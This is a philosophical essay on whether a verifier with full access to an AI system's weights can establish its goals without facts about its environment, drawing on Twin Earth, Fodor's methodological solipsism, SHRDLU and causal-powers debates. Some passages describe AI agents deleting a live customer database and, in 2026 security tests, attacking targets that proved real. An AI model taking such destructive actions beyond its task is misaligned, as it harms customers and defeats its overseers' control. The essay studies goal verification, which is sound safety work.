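# Whether narrow content is enough to verify an AI system's goals

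## What narrow and wide content are, and what a verifier wants to know

Goal verification means establishing what a trained AI system is aiming at, using evidence that does not rely on the system's own word. The verifier may be a developer, an outside auditor or a regulator. In the best case, the verifier can inspect the system's weights (the numbers set by training, which determine how the network turns inputs into outputs) and its activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs), and can rerun the system on any input. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1970s about whether the inside of a thinker settles what the thinker's beliefs and desires are about. If it does not, even full access to the weights may not be enough to establish the system's goals.

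Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the verifier's task as solving for unknown facts from known ones. He takes the form of the problem from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a human brain. But people can know almost everything about the algorithm an AI system runs, and about what the system would do under various conditions. In Chalmers's version, the interpreter therefore starts from the computational facts and solves for the system's attitudes. Chalmers adds "plus relevant environmental facts" in brackets, and most of the dispute is about whether the verifier needs those facts.

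A verifier would need more than a list of the concepts active in a network. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. A list of whole propositions would not be enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. He also found that the main tools of the time for reading a network's internals worked at best for states that resemble belief, and that it was not obvious how to extend them to goals. The question of whether internal facts are enough is therefore partly about an ideal verifier with better instruments than existed when he wrote.

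### Content and supervenience

The content of a mental or internal state is how it represents the world. The belief that water is liquid at room temperature represents a substance as having a property under certain conditions, and the belief is true if the world is that way. The content of a goal is what would have to be true for the system to have achieved it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* illustrates the difference between narrow and wide content with a penny in someone's pocket. An exact duplicate of the penny must have the same shape, but it need not be in anyone's pocket. Narrow content is like the shape, because a system's internal state fixes it entirely, so every exact duplicate of the system shares it, whatever its surroundings. Wide content, sometimes called broad content, depends partly on the system's surroundings or history, just as being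 in a pocket depends on where the penny is.

Philosophers usually put the point in terms of "supervenience". A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without some difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. Her copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. But it is still a forgery and would sell for much less, so authorship and price do not supervene on the molecules. Narrow content supervenes on a system's internal state by definition. The open question is whether the content of a goal does too, or at least as much of it as a verifier needs. Because a claim of supervenience covers every possible pair of internal duplicates, one possible pair with different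 contents is enough to refute it, which is why much of this literature relies on thought experiments about imaginary planets.

Chalmers offers a way to apply the distinction between narrow and wide content to AI systems even if they have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires. Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are attitudes to a proposition, such as the proposition that it is hot outside. He proposes a weaker notion, the *generalized propositional attitude*, which serves the same explanatory purpose without requiring a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly has such attitudes, since it represents the temperature as being 60 degrees now and aims at 70. Chalmers admits that it takes some work to say exactly when a system has an attitude of this sort. But with this notion, a verifier can ask what a system is aiming at, and whether its internals determine the answer, without deciding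 whether AI systems have minds.

### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

The best-known argument for wide content comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is very like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans is not H2O. It has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, but it tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth at that time, has a counterpart on Twin Earth who is an exact duplicate of him in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, and his twin's refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that "meanings" just "ain't in the head", by which he meant that a speaker's psychological state does not determine what the speaker's words refer to.

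Putnam's conclusion was about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended it to thoughts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. On their view, Oscar believes that water is wet and his twin does not. The twin has a belief that plays the same role in his mental life, but it is about XYZ.

The story has a well-known flaw. The human body is mostly water, so a man on a planet without H2O could not be Oscar's exact duplicate. Other examples of Putnam's avoid this problem. In one, Twin Earth's saucepans are made of molybdenum instead of aluminium, and the names of the two metals are swapped. Using a machine instead of a man also avoids it. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, that interact with the world only through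 language. Both process the same "water" tokens, but one refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. He sees no obvious reason why, if existing language models can refer at all, what they refer to could not depend on their environment in a similar way. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) draws on two ideas from the same tradition to explain how a language model's words could refer to things in the world. The first is that the natural history of a word's use can largely determine its reference. The second is that speakers defer to experts, as Putnam did when he talked about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart.

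The second famous case depends on deference. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then asks the reader to imagine the same man with the same physical history from birth, including the words he has heard and spoken, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments as well. In that community, Burge argues, the man has no beliefs about arthritis at all. His fear about his thigh has a different content, and it may well be true. The patient is internally the same in both situations, but his beliefs differ because the people around him use a word differently.

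Burge thought the argument worked for a wide range of concepts, including sofas and contracts. This makes his case more pressing for AI than Putnam's. Many of the goals anyone would want to check in an AI system concern things like contracts, where a community decides what counts as one, and few concern the hidden chemistry of a liquid.

Neither story shows that thoughts are located outside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with Donald Davidson's example of sunburn. A patch of red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is still on the skin. Similarly, a verifier might identify the activations that carry a system's goal and still not know what the goal is about.

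Philosophers have responded to the two cases in three ways. Some, including Burge and Robert Stalnaker, hold that all or nearly all content is wide. Others, including Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal, hold that the cases do not show that any content is wide. Segal points out that people once reasoned about phlogiston, which does not exist, so their surroundings cannot have supplied what their thoughts were about. They would have reasoned and acted the same way whether or not phlogiston existed. He also doubts that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh has the concept of arthritis. A third group holds that thoughts have both narrow and wide content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people's intuitions differed when experimental philosophers tested such thought experiments on them, so intuitions about the cases do not settle the matter.

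In that debate, internalists hold a view about what kinds of content there are. For goal verification, it is more useful to classify people by what they think a verifier needs. Here, an internalist holds that narrow content is enough, and an externalist holds that the verifier needs wide content as well. The two classifications can differ for the same person. Chalmers, for example, thinks that all mental states have both kinds of content, but suggests that narrow content may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability.

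### The argument that narrow content is enough

No single publication seems to make the whole internalist argument for AI systems. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. A system's internal state fixes its causal powers, meaning what it can bring about, compared across the same range of circumstances.
2. Its causal powers fix its behaviour.
3. Goal verification is about behaviour.
4. So narrow content, which is the content that the internal state fixes, is enough for goal verification.

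The first premise comes from Jerry Fodor, who used it in 1987 to argue about human psychology. He reasoned that beliefs and desires cause behaviour by virtue of their content, and that causal powers must be internal to whatever has them, so some kind of content must be internal too. Burge rejected the premise, and its defence depends on comparing duplicates in the same surroundings.

The third premise has no comparable precedent in the literature. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, come close to it, since they want the study of language models to start from behaviour. But an internalist would have trouble relying on them, because they argue that methods for matching a model's internal representations or circuits to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to deliver the results the field needs.

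The premises, if true, also show only that the internal state is enough, not that narrow content is. Narrow content supervenes on that state, but the state need not supervene on narrow content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a washing machine and a paper bag are mentally just alike, since neither has any mental properties, yet they are physically very different. Two AI systems could similarly share their narrow content and still differ inside in ways that affect what they do. The internalist therefore has to add that narrow content preserves enough of the internal state to support the predictions a verifier wants. Chalmers himself grants that explanations based on the algorithm will often predict better than explanations based on attitudes. He values explanations based on attitudes because people can follow them and because they give the system's reasons for acting.

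Externalists reply that a catastrophe is a state of the world, and that the same outputs from the same internal state can cause one in some surroundings but not in others. A verifier who wants to rule out a catastrophe must therefore know what the system's goal is about in the world, which is the goal's wide content.

### Three jobs for narrow content

A verifier might want to use narrow content to predict the system's outputs, state its goal, or rule out harmful outcomes, and whether narrow content is enough depends on which of these the verifier wants. Chalmers's thermostat is a simple example that shows how they differ. Suppose two thermostats come off the same production line and are both set to 70 degrees. One switches a radiator on and off in a bedroom. The other controls a heater in a storeroom, where somebody has stacked drums of solvent against it.

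A thermostat opens or closes a switch. Its mechanism determines which it does at each temperature, so anyone who understands the mechanism can predict the output without knowing which room the thermostat is in. The prediction is conditional on the temperature, which depends on the room. Similarly, a language model's weights and sampling settings determine its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each output for each input.

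Stating the goal is harder. Both thermostats aim at *the temperature here is 70 degrees*, but only one aims at a bedroom at 70 degrees. An internalist will say that the shared version is an adequate statement of the goal. Chalmers similarly suggests that an interpreter can usually replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" without losing much explanatory power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for such descriptions. "Around here" picks out different things in different places, and ordinary words like "liquid" and "lake" may have wide content themselves, so that the description needs a further description, and so on. The shared version also sometimes seems to leave out what the goal was. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a mouse in a grid that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching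 for something yellow. If the mouse's goal is cheese, that is partly because of its environment.

Ruling out harm is a third job. The two thermostats are identical inside, but closing the switch warms the bedroom and may start a fire in the storeroom. To predict which will happen, a verifier has to check what is in the room. This job can also be easier than the second, since a thermostat with its wires cut won't start a fire, whatever its goal.

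Narrow content may therefore be enough to predict outputs but not to rule out harm. In the four-step argument, "behaviour" could mean either the output (the switch closing) or the harm (the fire). If it means the switch closing, the second premise is hard to deny, given the temperature, but the third is doubtful, because the verifier is worried about fires. If it means the fire, the third premise is plausible, but the second holds only if the contents of the storeroom are also specified.

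## Winograd's block-world program and methodological solipsism

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which he described in 1971, conversed in English about a robot arm and a table covered with coloured toy blocks. *SHRDLU the Robot* explains that the computer simulated the arm, the table and the blocks and drew them on a screen. A user typed orders and questions, and the program moved the simulated blocks and replied.

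The program still had to plan. In an example from *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a user asks for a red block that is under a green one, so the program must first find space for the green block. A component called PLANNER made the deductions, using rules about how blocks on a table behave. The program could also report the current state of the table, recall earlier states and discuss the "motives" for its actions.

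Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, used Winograd's program SHRDLU to defend a rule for psychologists. Winograd had arranged the machine's memory so that it held the data it would have held if there had been real blocks. Fodor wrote that all the machine's beliefs were therefore false, and that this made no difference to its processing. His argument still holds if the beliefs were really about the records in memory that stood for blocks, and so were mostly true, because the program would run the same way on either interpretation.

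### The formality condition

Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation of it, and that to hope for the same thing is to stand in a different relation to a representation with the same content. He also held that mental processes are computations and that computations depend only on the form of representations, a restriction he called the formality condition. By "form" he meant something like the shape of the symbols, and he counted an operation as formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning.

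Suppose a simplified program like SHRDLU has the expression ON(GREEN3, RED1) in its memory, and the user asks for RED1. One rule has the program look for any expression of the form ON(x, RED1) and, if it finds one, move x first. To apply the rule, the program compares strings of characters with each other, never with blocks. If a programmer replaced "RED1" with "Q7" everywhere in the system, the plan would be the same apart from the label. The program also could not treat two expressions of the same form differently just because they referred to different things. Fodor concluded that two thoughts can differ in content only if their representations differ in form, at least where the content helps to explain behaviour.

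In *States' rights*, a commentary published with Fodor's paper, Ned Block and Sylvain Bromberger asked why he included meaning among the properties to which mental processes have no access, since his arguments dealt only with truth and reference. Fodor replied that he hoped to explain content by the role a representation plays in inference, together with a theory of truth and reference, but had no argument for this. An internalist about goal verification needs that argument or a substitute, because narrow content is supposed to be a kind of content and not just a kind of form.

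Fodor got from the formality condition to his rule by imagining the mind as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The senses are "oracles" that occasionally write on the tape, and what they write depends on the light, sound and other energy reaching them. After that, only the form of the symbols affects what the machine does, so it would carry on in exactly the same way if a demon were typing them to deceive it. A psychologist who studies these processes can therefore sort mental states without reference to the surroundings they are about. Fodor called this methodological solipsism, a phrase he borrowed from Putnam. He did not mean that the outside world is unreal, or that thoughts are never about it. By 1987 he was defending a similar rule with an argument about causal powers.

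Eugene Charniak, in a commentary printed beside Block and Bromberger's, applied the same idea to a computer that uses a television camera to name the things people hold up to it. Suppose someone replaces the camera with a device that sends the signals a banana would produce, and holds up a picture of something else. The computer will answer "banana". Charniak concluded that a theory of how thoughts connect with the world would have no empirical consequences beyond those of the formal theory. This is plausible for the computer's answers, but much less so for their effects. Charniak also imagined a machine that could negotiate Boston traffic. If someone replaced its camera in the same way, it would crash even though its steering commands were the right response to the signals.

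### Oedipus and the description in mind

Besides drawing the analogy with computers, Fodor argued that psychologists explain behaviour by describing things as the agent thinks of them. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. We can expect him to court her if we know that he thought of her as Jocasta, but we cannot predict much if we know only that the woman he wanted to marry was his mother, because we do not know whether he thought of her that way.

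The example supports the internalist on prediction, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to rule out a catastrophe. The marriage was a disaster because Jocasta was Oedipus's mother, a fact that played no part in his plan. Fodor said explicitly that he was using "behaviour" in a restricted sense. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Mr Darcy, she is also insulting her future husband. A theory of the mental causes of her behaviour can explain the rudeness without explaining it under that second description. Fodor did not consider this a defect, because no theory explains everything under every description. But the third premise of the four-step argument for narrow content was that goal verification is about behaviour. If "behaviour" leaves out the descriptions under which an act does harm, Fodor's paper does not support that premise.

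He also compared two rules, "if P is the case, do such and such" and "if you believe that P is the case, do such and such". Someone with a false belief about P can comply with one and break the other. But trying to follow either rule amounts to the same thing, because an agent has to act on what it believes. Suppose an engineer gives a robot arm the rule "stop if there is a hand under the arm". The engineer can only build a machine that stops when it represents a hand as being there. A verifier who inspects the machine may be able to confirm that it always does this. Whether it also stops whenever there is a hand depends on the sensors, the lighting and where people put their hands.

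### Waiting for the other sciences

Fodor accepted that a "naturalistic" psychology, as he called it, could in principle study the relations between thoughts and the things they are about, but he objected that nobody would be in a position to do it. To state a scientific law connecting thoughts about salt with salt, a psychologist needs a description of salt that figures in laws. "What Granny likes with her herring" is not such a description, and Fodor thought that "salt" probably isn't either. "NaCl" is, but chemists had to discover that salt is NaCl. Since people can think about anything, the psychologist would have to wait until every other science was complete. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield had similarly complained in 1933 that science could define the word "salt" but had no precise way of defining "love" or "hate".

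Fodor was writing about psychologists, but people who check AI systems face a similar problem. To fully specify the wide content of a system's goal, they would need a full description of the environment in which the system will operate, including everything its representations refer to there. A developer usually has no such description, and may be selling the same system to thousands of customers whose circumstances differ. If externalists are asking for a full specification of wide content, no verifier can supply it.

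Fodor's argument depends on the demand for laws, and he conceded, citing Hartry Field, that some theories of meaning need only a way of referring to salt, however unscientific. Most verifiers don't need laws either. To find out whether SHRDLU could drop a block on someone's foot, an inspector can check whether the computer is connected to an arm, without a law about blocks or a finished physics. The argument does create a difficulty when the verifier has to approve a system before knowing where people will use it, or cannot list the harms to look for. It is a reason to doubt that wide content can be completely specified, but a verifier can often discover the facts on which a particular harm depends.

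### Stich's challenge

Stephen Stich accepted that psychology should ignore surroundings, and argued that it should therefore also ignore content. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (reprinted in 2011), he restates the argument using the belief that Eisenhower played golf. A physical duplicate of Stich in a distant part of the universe would have a belief about a different statesman. Physical duplicates must share every state that a psychologist uses to explain behaviour. Since they don't share the content of this belief, that content cannot be one of those states.

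In its place he proposed the syntactic theory of the mind. The theorist assigns a formula to each relevant brain state so that the causal relations between the states mirror the formal relations between the formulas. For example, a state assigned "if p then q" and a state assigned "p" might together tend to cause a state assigned "q". The theory's generalisations are about the formulas, so the theorist doesn't have to decide what p and q mean.

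If Stich is right, then a purely formal description of a neural network does not specify a goal. Such a description of SHRDLU might include that ON(RED1, GREEN3) is on a list of targets, and that the program issues commands until the same expression appears on a list of current facts. Nothing in this description is about blocks, and it could equally well fit a program for stacking containers on a ship. Fodor had made a similar point about a machine that answers questions about baseball. It may print that Robin Roberts won 28 games, and a programmer may take this to be about the pitcher, but that interpretation has no effect on the computation.

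But Fodor also wanted psychology to keep beliefs and desires, including their contents. To reconcile content with formal mechanisms, he placed them at different levels. *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways* (Devitt, 1991) sets out this approach in detail. It is roughly a law that tall parents have tall children, although the mechanism behind it involves genes and its description does not mention height. Fodor thought that the laws of psychology similarly mention content, while the mechanisms that implement them are formal.

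Michael Devitt objected that anyone could rescue any popular belief from science by claiming that it belonged to another level. He required that the higher level explain something the lower one does not, and that its properties depend suitably on those of the lower level. Fodor's reply also leaves a practical gap, because even if a network's goal exists at a higher level than its arithmetic, a verifier who has only the arithmetic still needs a method for working out what the goal is.

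### Form, syntax and narrow meaning

Devitt thought the argument had gone wrong earlier, because Fodor used "formal", "syntactic" and "nonsemantic" as near synonyms. In the ordinary sense, a symbol's formal properties are physical features of the symbol itself, such as a pattern of switches in a computer. Its syntactic properties depend on its relations to other symbols. A symbol may also have a narrow meaning, which depends partly on how it is connected to the system's inputs and perhaps its outputs. In this narrow sense, a symbol in someone's head means *echidna* and not *platypus* because the sensory inputs typical of echidnas lead to it. Physical duplicates share those connections, so methodological solipsism gives no reason to exclude them. Devitt concluded that the argument, so far as it works, supports a psychology of narrow meanings, not pure syntax.

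He thought the mistake was easy to make because philosophers concentrated on the steps from one thought to another. The analogy with computers gives good reason to treat those steps as purely syntactic. But psychologists also have to explain how sensory inputs produce thoughts and how thoughts produce behaviour, and relations among symbols cannot explain why one kind of input leads to one symbol and not another.

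The internalist can partly answer Stich by describing which inputs activate a given representation in a network and which outputs follow from it. If a robot's representation becomes active when its camera faces a block, and leads the arm to close around whatever is in front of it, we can describe it as a representation of something block-like and graspable. This method works poorly for SHRDLU because its inputs came from a keyboard and a simulated scene. The connections lead from the typed word "block" to a record in memory, and back to more words and pictures.

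Some of the disagreement between Stich and Devitt is about terminology. Stich distinguishes "skinny" syntax, which covers only a state's relations to other internal states, from "fat" syntax, which also covers its causal links with stimuli and behaviour. He says he always meant the fat kind, although his earlier writing was not always clear about it. But Stich also argues that narrow content, as Fodor came to define it, would be too coarse for psychology. His example is Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf. If a trusted friend told either Keller or Stich that there was a fat cat in the room, they would believe it, and their beliefs would have the same narrow content on Fodor's definition. Yet many sights and sounds could produce the belief in Stich but not in Keller, so a psychologist who knew only the narrow content would miss differences in how the two would respond.

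The objection is weaker against Devitt, whose narrow meanings depend on links with inputs and would probably differ between Stich and Keller. But a finer account of narrow content is closer to a full description of how the system works. It predicts more, but it is further from the simple statement of a goal that a verifier hoped content would provide.

### Marr's theory of vision

Burge rejected the assumption that explanatory psychology must ignore surroundings. He advised philosophers to look at how psychologists classify mental states in practice. Francescotti notes that Burge, Patricia Kitcher and Robert Van Gulick all cited the theory of vision that David Marr published in 1982. Marr wanted to explain how the visual system works out the shapes of things from the light reaching the eyes. That light alone is often compatible with many scenes, and on Marr's account the visual system can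 distinguish between them by using general facts about the environment.

One such fact is that most objects are rigid. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid body are enough to determine the points' arrangement in three dimensions, provided they do not all lie in one plane. A visual system that treats moving points as parts of a rigid body will therefore usually be right in a world like ours. Burge (1986) argued that theories of this kind classify visual states partly by what normally causes them. In his example, a visual state that represents thin shadows in one environment could represent thin cracks in another, even though the perceiver's body is the same in both.

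Segal denied that Marr's theory has this consequence. He held that the theory gives both perceivers the same, less specific content, which applies to thin shadows and thin cracks alike. Frances Egan replied differently in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992). She accepted that the contents in Marr's theory are typically wide, but argued that the theory classifies states by the formal operations the system performs, not by their contents. To say that a visual mechanism assumes rigidity is to say that it works in a way that succeeds if objects are rigid. The same mechanism could exist in a world where objects were not rigid, although an animal that depended on it might not survive long.

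Egan supports her view with an example from Martin Davies. Suppose a component of the visual system works out the surface structure of objects from the differences between the images in the two eyes. A physically identical component in another creature's auditory system works out certain properties of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two, neither creature would behave any differently. Egan concludes that the components are computationally the same, although one represents surfaces and the other represents sounds. This is a stronger result for a verifier than thought experiments about water on another planet, because someone with only a formal description of the component could not tell whether it dealt with sight or hearing.

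Philosophers did not settle the dispute over Marr. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, claims only that psychology will probably classify states without reference to surroundings, not that it must. By the time she wrote *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness*, externalism was clearly more popular. A verifier who accepts Egan's account of how to classify computational states may still need wide facts, because Egan holds that explaining an organism's success or failure requires further assumptions about its normal environment.

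### The three jobs for SHRDLU

A purely formal description is enough to predict SHRDLU's outputs. Given the program, the contents of its memory and what the user types, an observer could work out every reply and every command to the simulated arm. She would not need to know that there were no blocks, or even that the program was supposed to be about blocks.

The same description captures only part of the program's goal. It can show that an expression functions as a goal rather than a record of fact, because the program acts to bring about the arrangement the expression describes. It can also show which arrangement of symbols would count as success. But Winograd supplied the interpretation "put the red block on the green one," which the form of the symbols does not determine.

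A purely formal description also cannot rule out harm. Suppose an engineer connected SHRDLU's commands to a real arm above a real table and gave the program the same data. It would produce the same plan and commands, but now a block could land on somebody's hand. Something similar happened in the security tests of 2026, when AI agents attacked targets that turned out to be real. SHRDLU was harmless because nobody had connected it to an arm, and an inspector would have had to look outside the program to learn that.

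## Two copies of one model and the argument from causal powers

Suppose a company runs two copies of a language model as agents, which can send commands to other software and act on the replies. One copy works in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with a dummy database that engineers wipe every night. The other works on the live database, which holds customers' orders. The copies have the same weights and the same instruction to free up disk space, and their first queries return the same text. Each copy then sends a command to delete the largest table. The command does no harm in the sandbox, but on the live database it deletes the customers' orders.

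The two copies resemble Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth, but this case is possible in practice because anyone can copy a file of weights exactly. The copies also challenge the first half of the internalist's argument, which was that a system's internal state fixes its causal powers, and these fix its behaviour. Both copies have the same internal state, but only one of them destroyed anything of value.

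### Fodor's argument of 1987

Fodor defended the first of these claims in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He argued that exact duplicates share their causal powers but can differ in wide content, so the content that causes behaviour must be narrow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how externalists have attacked the claim that causal powers are intrinsic to whatever has them. One of the two arguments for that claim is that causation is local. A person's surroundings can affect what the person does only by first affecting something inside the person. Likewise, a database can affect a model's output only through the text it returns. If both databases return the same text, the difference between them can't affect the output.

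The other supporting claim is that powers should be compared across the same range of circumstances. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth cannot. This doesn't make the astronaut stronger, because the stronger person is the one who could lift more in the same place. By this standard the two copies have the same powers, because if an engineer swapped them, the copy from the sandbox would delete the orders and the other would delete the dummy table.

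Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour*, defends the same standard with the example of a toaster, which has the power to toast bread even if nobody has ever plugged it in. In the same way, the sandbox copy has the power to destroy the orders, although it has never been near them. A verifier can therefore use sandbox tests to reveal a power that matters outside the sandbox, provided they ask what the same commands would do there.

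Fodor also argued that scientists ignore differences that don't affect causal powers. He called a particle an "H-particle" whenever a certain dime of his was heads up and a "T-particle" whenever it was tails up, so he could convert every particle in the universe by turning over the dime. He thought a physicist who used these categories would be mad, and that psychologists who distinguished Oscar's mental states from his twin's would be making the same mistake. Egan replied that sorting particles by their relations is fine in principle, but that H-particles explain nothing that ordinary physics doesn't. A copy's connection to the live database, however, explains why the orders have gone.

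Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, objected more generally that scientists don't sort things only by their causal powers, which concern what a thing can go on to do. They also sort things by their histories and relations, as biologists do with species and sociologists with criminals. The victims of the Hiroshima bombing, for example, share a history that helps to explain their illnesses, whatever they are able to do. Wilson concluded that the argument uses "causal powers" in two senses. The claim that scientists sort things by their causal powers requires a broad sense, while the claim that those powers depend only on a thing's intrinsic properties requires a narrow one.

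He also described the reply that scientists may use relational categories only until they can separate an object's own properties from its surroundings. Physicists, for example, started with weight, which depends on where an object is, and separated it into the object's mass and the gravitational force acting on it. On this view, the damage to a survivor's cells explains her cancer, and the bombing is only how we first picked her out. An internalist could try the same with "dangerous on the live database" by separating what the model does with a given input from what the model is connected to.

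### Hearts, spaceships and charcoal

Burge's first objection was that causation can be local even if states are classified by their surroundings. The local steps in a process need not determine what kind of process it is. Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, illustrates this with a cash machine. The mechanism that pays out money from her account could equally well hand out green slips of paper whose numbers identify which employees she should lay off. Causation is local in both cases, but someone who examined only the mechanism couldn't tell whether it was dispensing money or layoff instructions.

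Burge later argued, from how the sciences classify things and explain events, that mental and physical properties don't exclude each other as causes. Delić (2019), in *Burge on Mental Causation*, thinks this analysis falls short without an account of how mental causation works. An internalist can make the same objection here, since it is clear how activations cause an output but much less clear what is added by their being about one database rather than another.

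Burge's second objection was that we usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. He imagined an organ similar to the heart whose function was to pump waste instead of blood, and supposed that a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. Comparing them across circumstances suggests that they have the same powers, but it would still be reasonable to count them as different kinds of organ. People treat software in much the same way. An engineer may call one copy of a model a test agent and the other a database administrator, and give them different permissions.

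A heart's place in the body determines its normal environment, but a model's normal environment is harder to identify. The model was trained in one environment, its developer had another in mind, and each customer uses it in yet another. Unless the verifier has a reason to treat one of these as normal, she cannot use Burge's point to decide which powers to attribute to the two copies.

Burge also tried to use Fodor's own test against him. In Gaukroger's summary, Oscar and his twin are both on a spaceship that carries equal quantities of H2O and XYZ. A woman called Chloe knows which planet each man grew up on. When Oscar asks for "water", she brings him H2O, and when his twin makes the same sounds, she brings him XYZ. The men are internally identical and in the same place, yet their requests have different effects. Burge concluded that, by Fodor's test, they have different causal powers.

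Gaukroger answers that the circumstances are not really the same, because Chloe has different beliefs about the two men. If they swapped places without her noticing, she would bring each the other's drink. She formed her beliefs by finding out where the men had lived, and Gaukroger denies that the contents of the men's thoughts caused those beliefs.

A software version of the case makes this reply seem right. Suppose both copies send their commands through one gateway, which carries out the commands of the copy with the live credentials and discards the other's. The same command then has different effects depending on which copy sends it. But if an engineer swaps the credentials, the effects swap too, and nobody would conclude that the models had swapped anything else.

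Gaukroger has more difficulty with an example from Gareth Evans. Two men with identical mental states each think "my cat is in this room", and each searches his own room. She cannot compare them by swapping them, because a man who moves to the other room then has a thought about that room instead. She grants that the test doesn't apply, but argues that this is little help to externalists, whose theories nearly always depend on a thinker's history and not on his current location. Anyone who knows a man's internal state and which room he is in already knows where he will look.

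The two copies of the model are more like Evans's men than like Oscar and his twin. On some theories, Oscar and his twin have different concepts because they grew up among different liquids. That reason doesn't apply to the copies, because they come from the same training run. Both might have the goal of deleting the largest table in *this* database, and the only difference would be which database that was.

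Gaukroger also claims that internal state plus context predicts behaviour at least as well as wide content does. Suppose somebody moves Oscar's twin to Earth without his knowledge. An observer who knows about his past but not the move will predict that he is about to drink XYZ, and will be wrong. An observer who knows only his internal state will predict that he is about to drink the local watery stuff, which is less precise but true. The label "sandbox copy" can mislead a verifier in the same way, because it records where a copy has been running. It becomes dangerous when an engineer connects that copy to the live system and forgets to change the label.

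An example in Lalor's *It Is What You Think* (1997) is harder for her to accommodate. A man wants charcoal briquets for his grill. He couldn't recognise one and doesn't know what they are made of, but he looks up a dealer and buys what the dealer certifies as briquets. In a community that used the word for something else, he would have bought that instead. Lalor concludes that the regularity in his behaviour lies in his dealings with briquets, not in the details of how he moves his body.

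Agents with tools often work like this. Suppose an agent is told to delete "expired" records and looks up the company's rules to find out which ones have expired. Identical copies at two companies will soon read different rules and send different commands. Someone who knows that the agent aims to delete whatever its company counts as expired can predict which records it will delete without following every step. Gaukroger can reply that the rules affect the agent only through the text it reads, so its internal state and context still determine what it does. That is true, but an observer who predicted its behavior from these alone would have to know the contents of every file it was going to open. Wide content can therefore save a great deal of work in predicting outputs over a long task, though it is not indispensable.

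### The test of 1991

By 1991 Fodor no longer thought that comparing people in the same circumstances was enough. Baker quotes him admitting that Oscar's utterance is a request for water wherever he makes it, and that his twin's is a request for the other liquid. Under those descriptions, their behaviour differs even in the same place. Fodor also accepted that some relational properties are causal powers. Whether a rock is a planet depends on what it orbits, and this affects its path and what it may collide with. He therefore needed a principle that would count being a planet as a causal power without also counting wide content as one.

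Fodor's principle was that a difference between two causes is a difference in causal power only if its link with the difference in their effects is not a conceptual truth. Thoughts about water lead people to drill for water, and thoughts about XYZ lead people to drill for XYZ. Fodor held that this is true simply because of how we describe the drilling. By contrast, if thinking about topology gave people headaches, the connection could have been otherwise, and those thoughts would have a real power to cause headaches.

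Stich found a loophole in Fodor's test. Suppose water is George Bush's favourite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that people who think about Bush's favourite drink drill for water, so the difference in wide content passes the test under that description. Fodor added a requirement to exclude such redescriptions but never wrote out the amended test in full, so Baker had to reconstruct it.

The test gives a mixed result for the two copies. Given that each copy deletes a table, it is a conceptual truth that the one working on the live database deletes a live table, so being on the live database is not a causal power in relation to that effect. But the deletion also means that some customers never receive their parcels. A backup could have prevented that further event, so it is hard to see it as a mere redescription of the deletion. Fodor allowed that a property might be a causal power in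 relation to one effect and not another. So by his own later test, two copies with the same weights seem to differ in their causal powers in relation to the harm.

Baker tried to show that wide content passes the test. She imagined two contestants who are exact duplicates, on identical quiz shows in different communities. Each has to identify a green stone, which is nephrite, and each says "The stone is jade." In the first community "jade" covers both jadeite and nephrite, so that contestant wins. In the second it covers only jadeite, so the other contestant loses. Their beliefs have different truth conditions, which helps to explain why only one of them wins enough to retire, and no conceptual truth connects those truth conditions with winning a quiz. The internalist can reply, as Gaukroger did to Burge, that the judges' rules are part of the circumstances, and that the contestants' results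 would have been reversed if they had swapped places and each been taken for a local.

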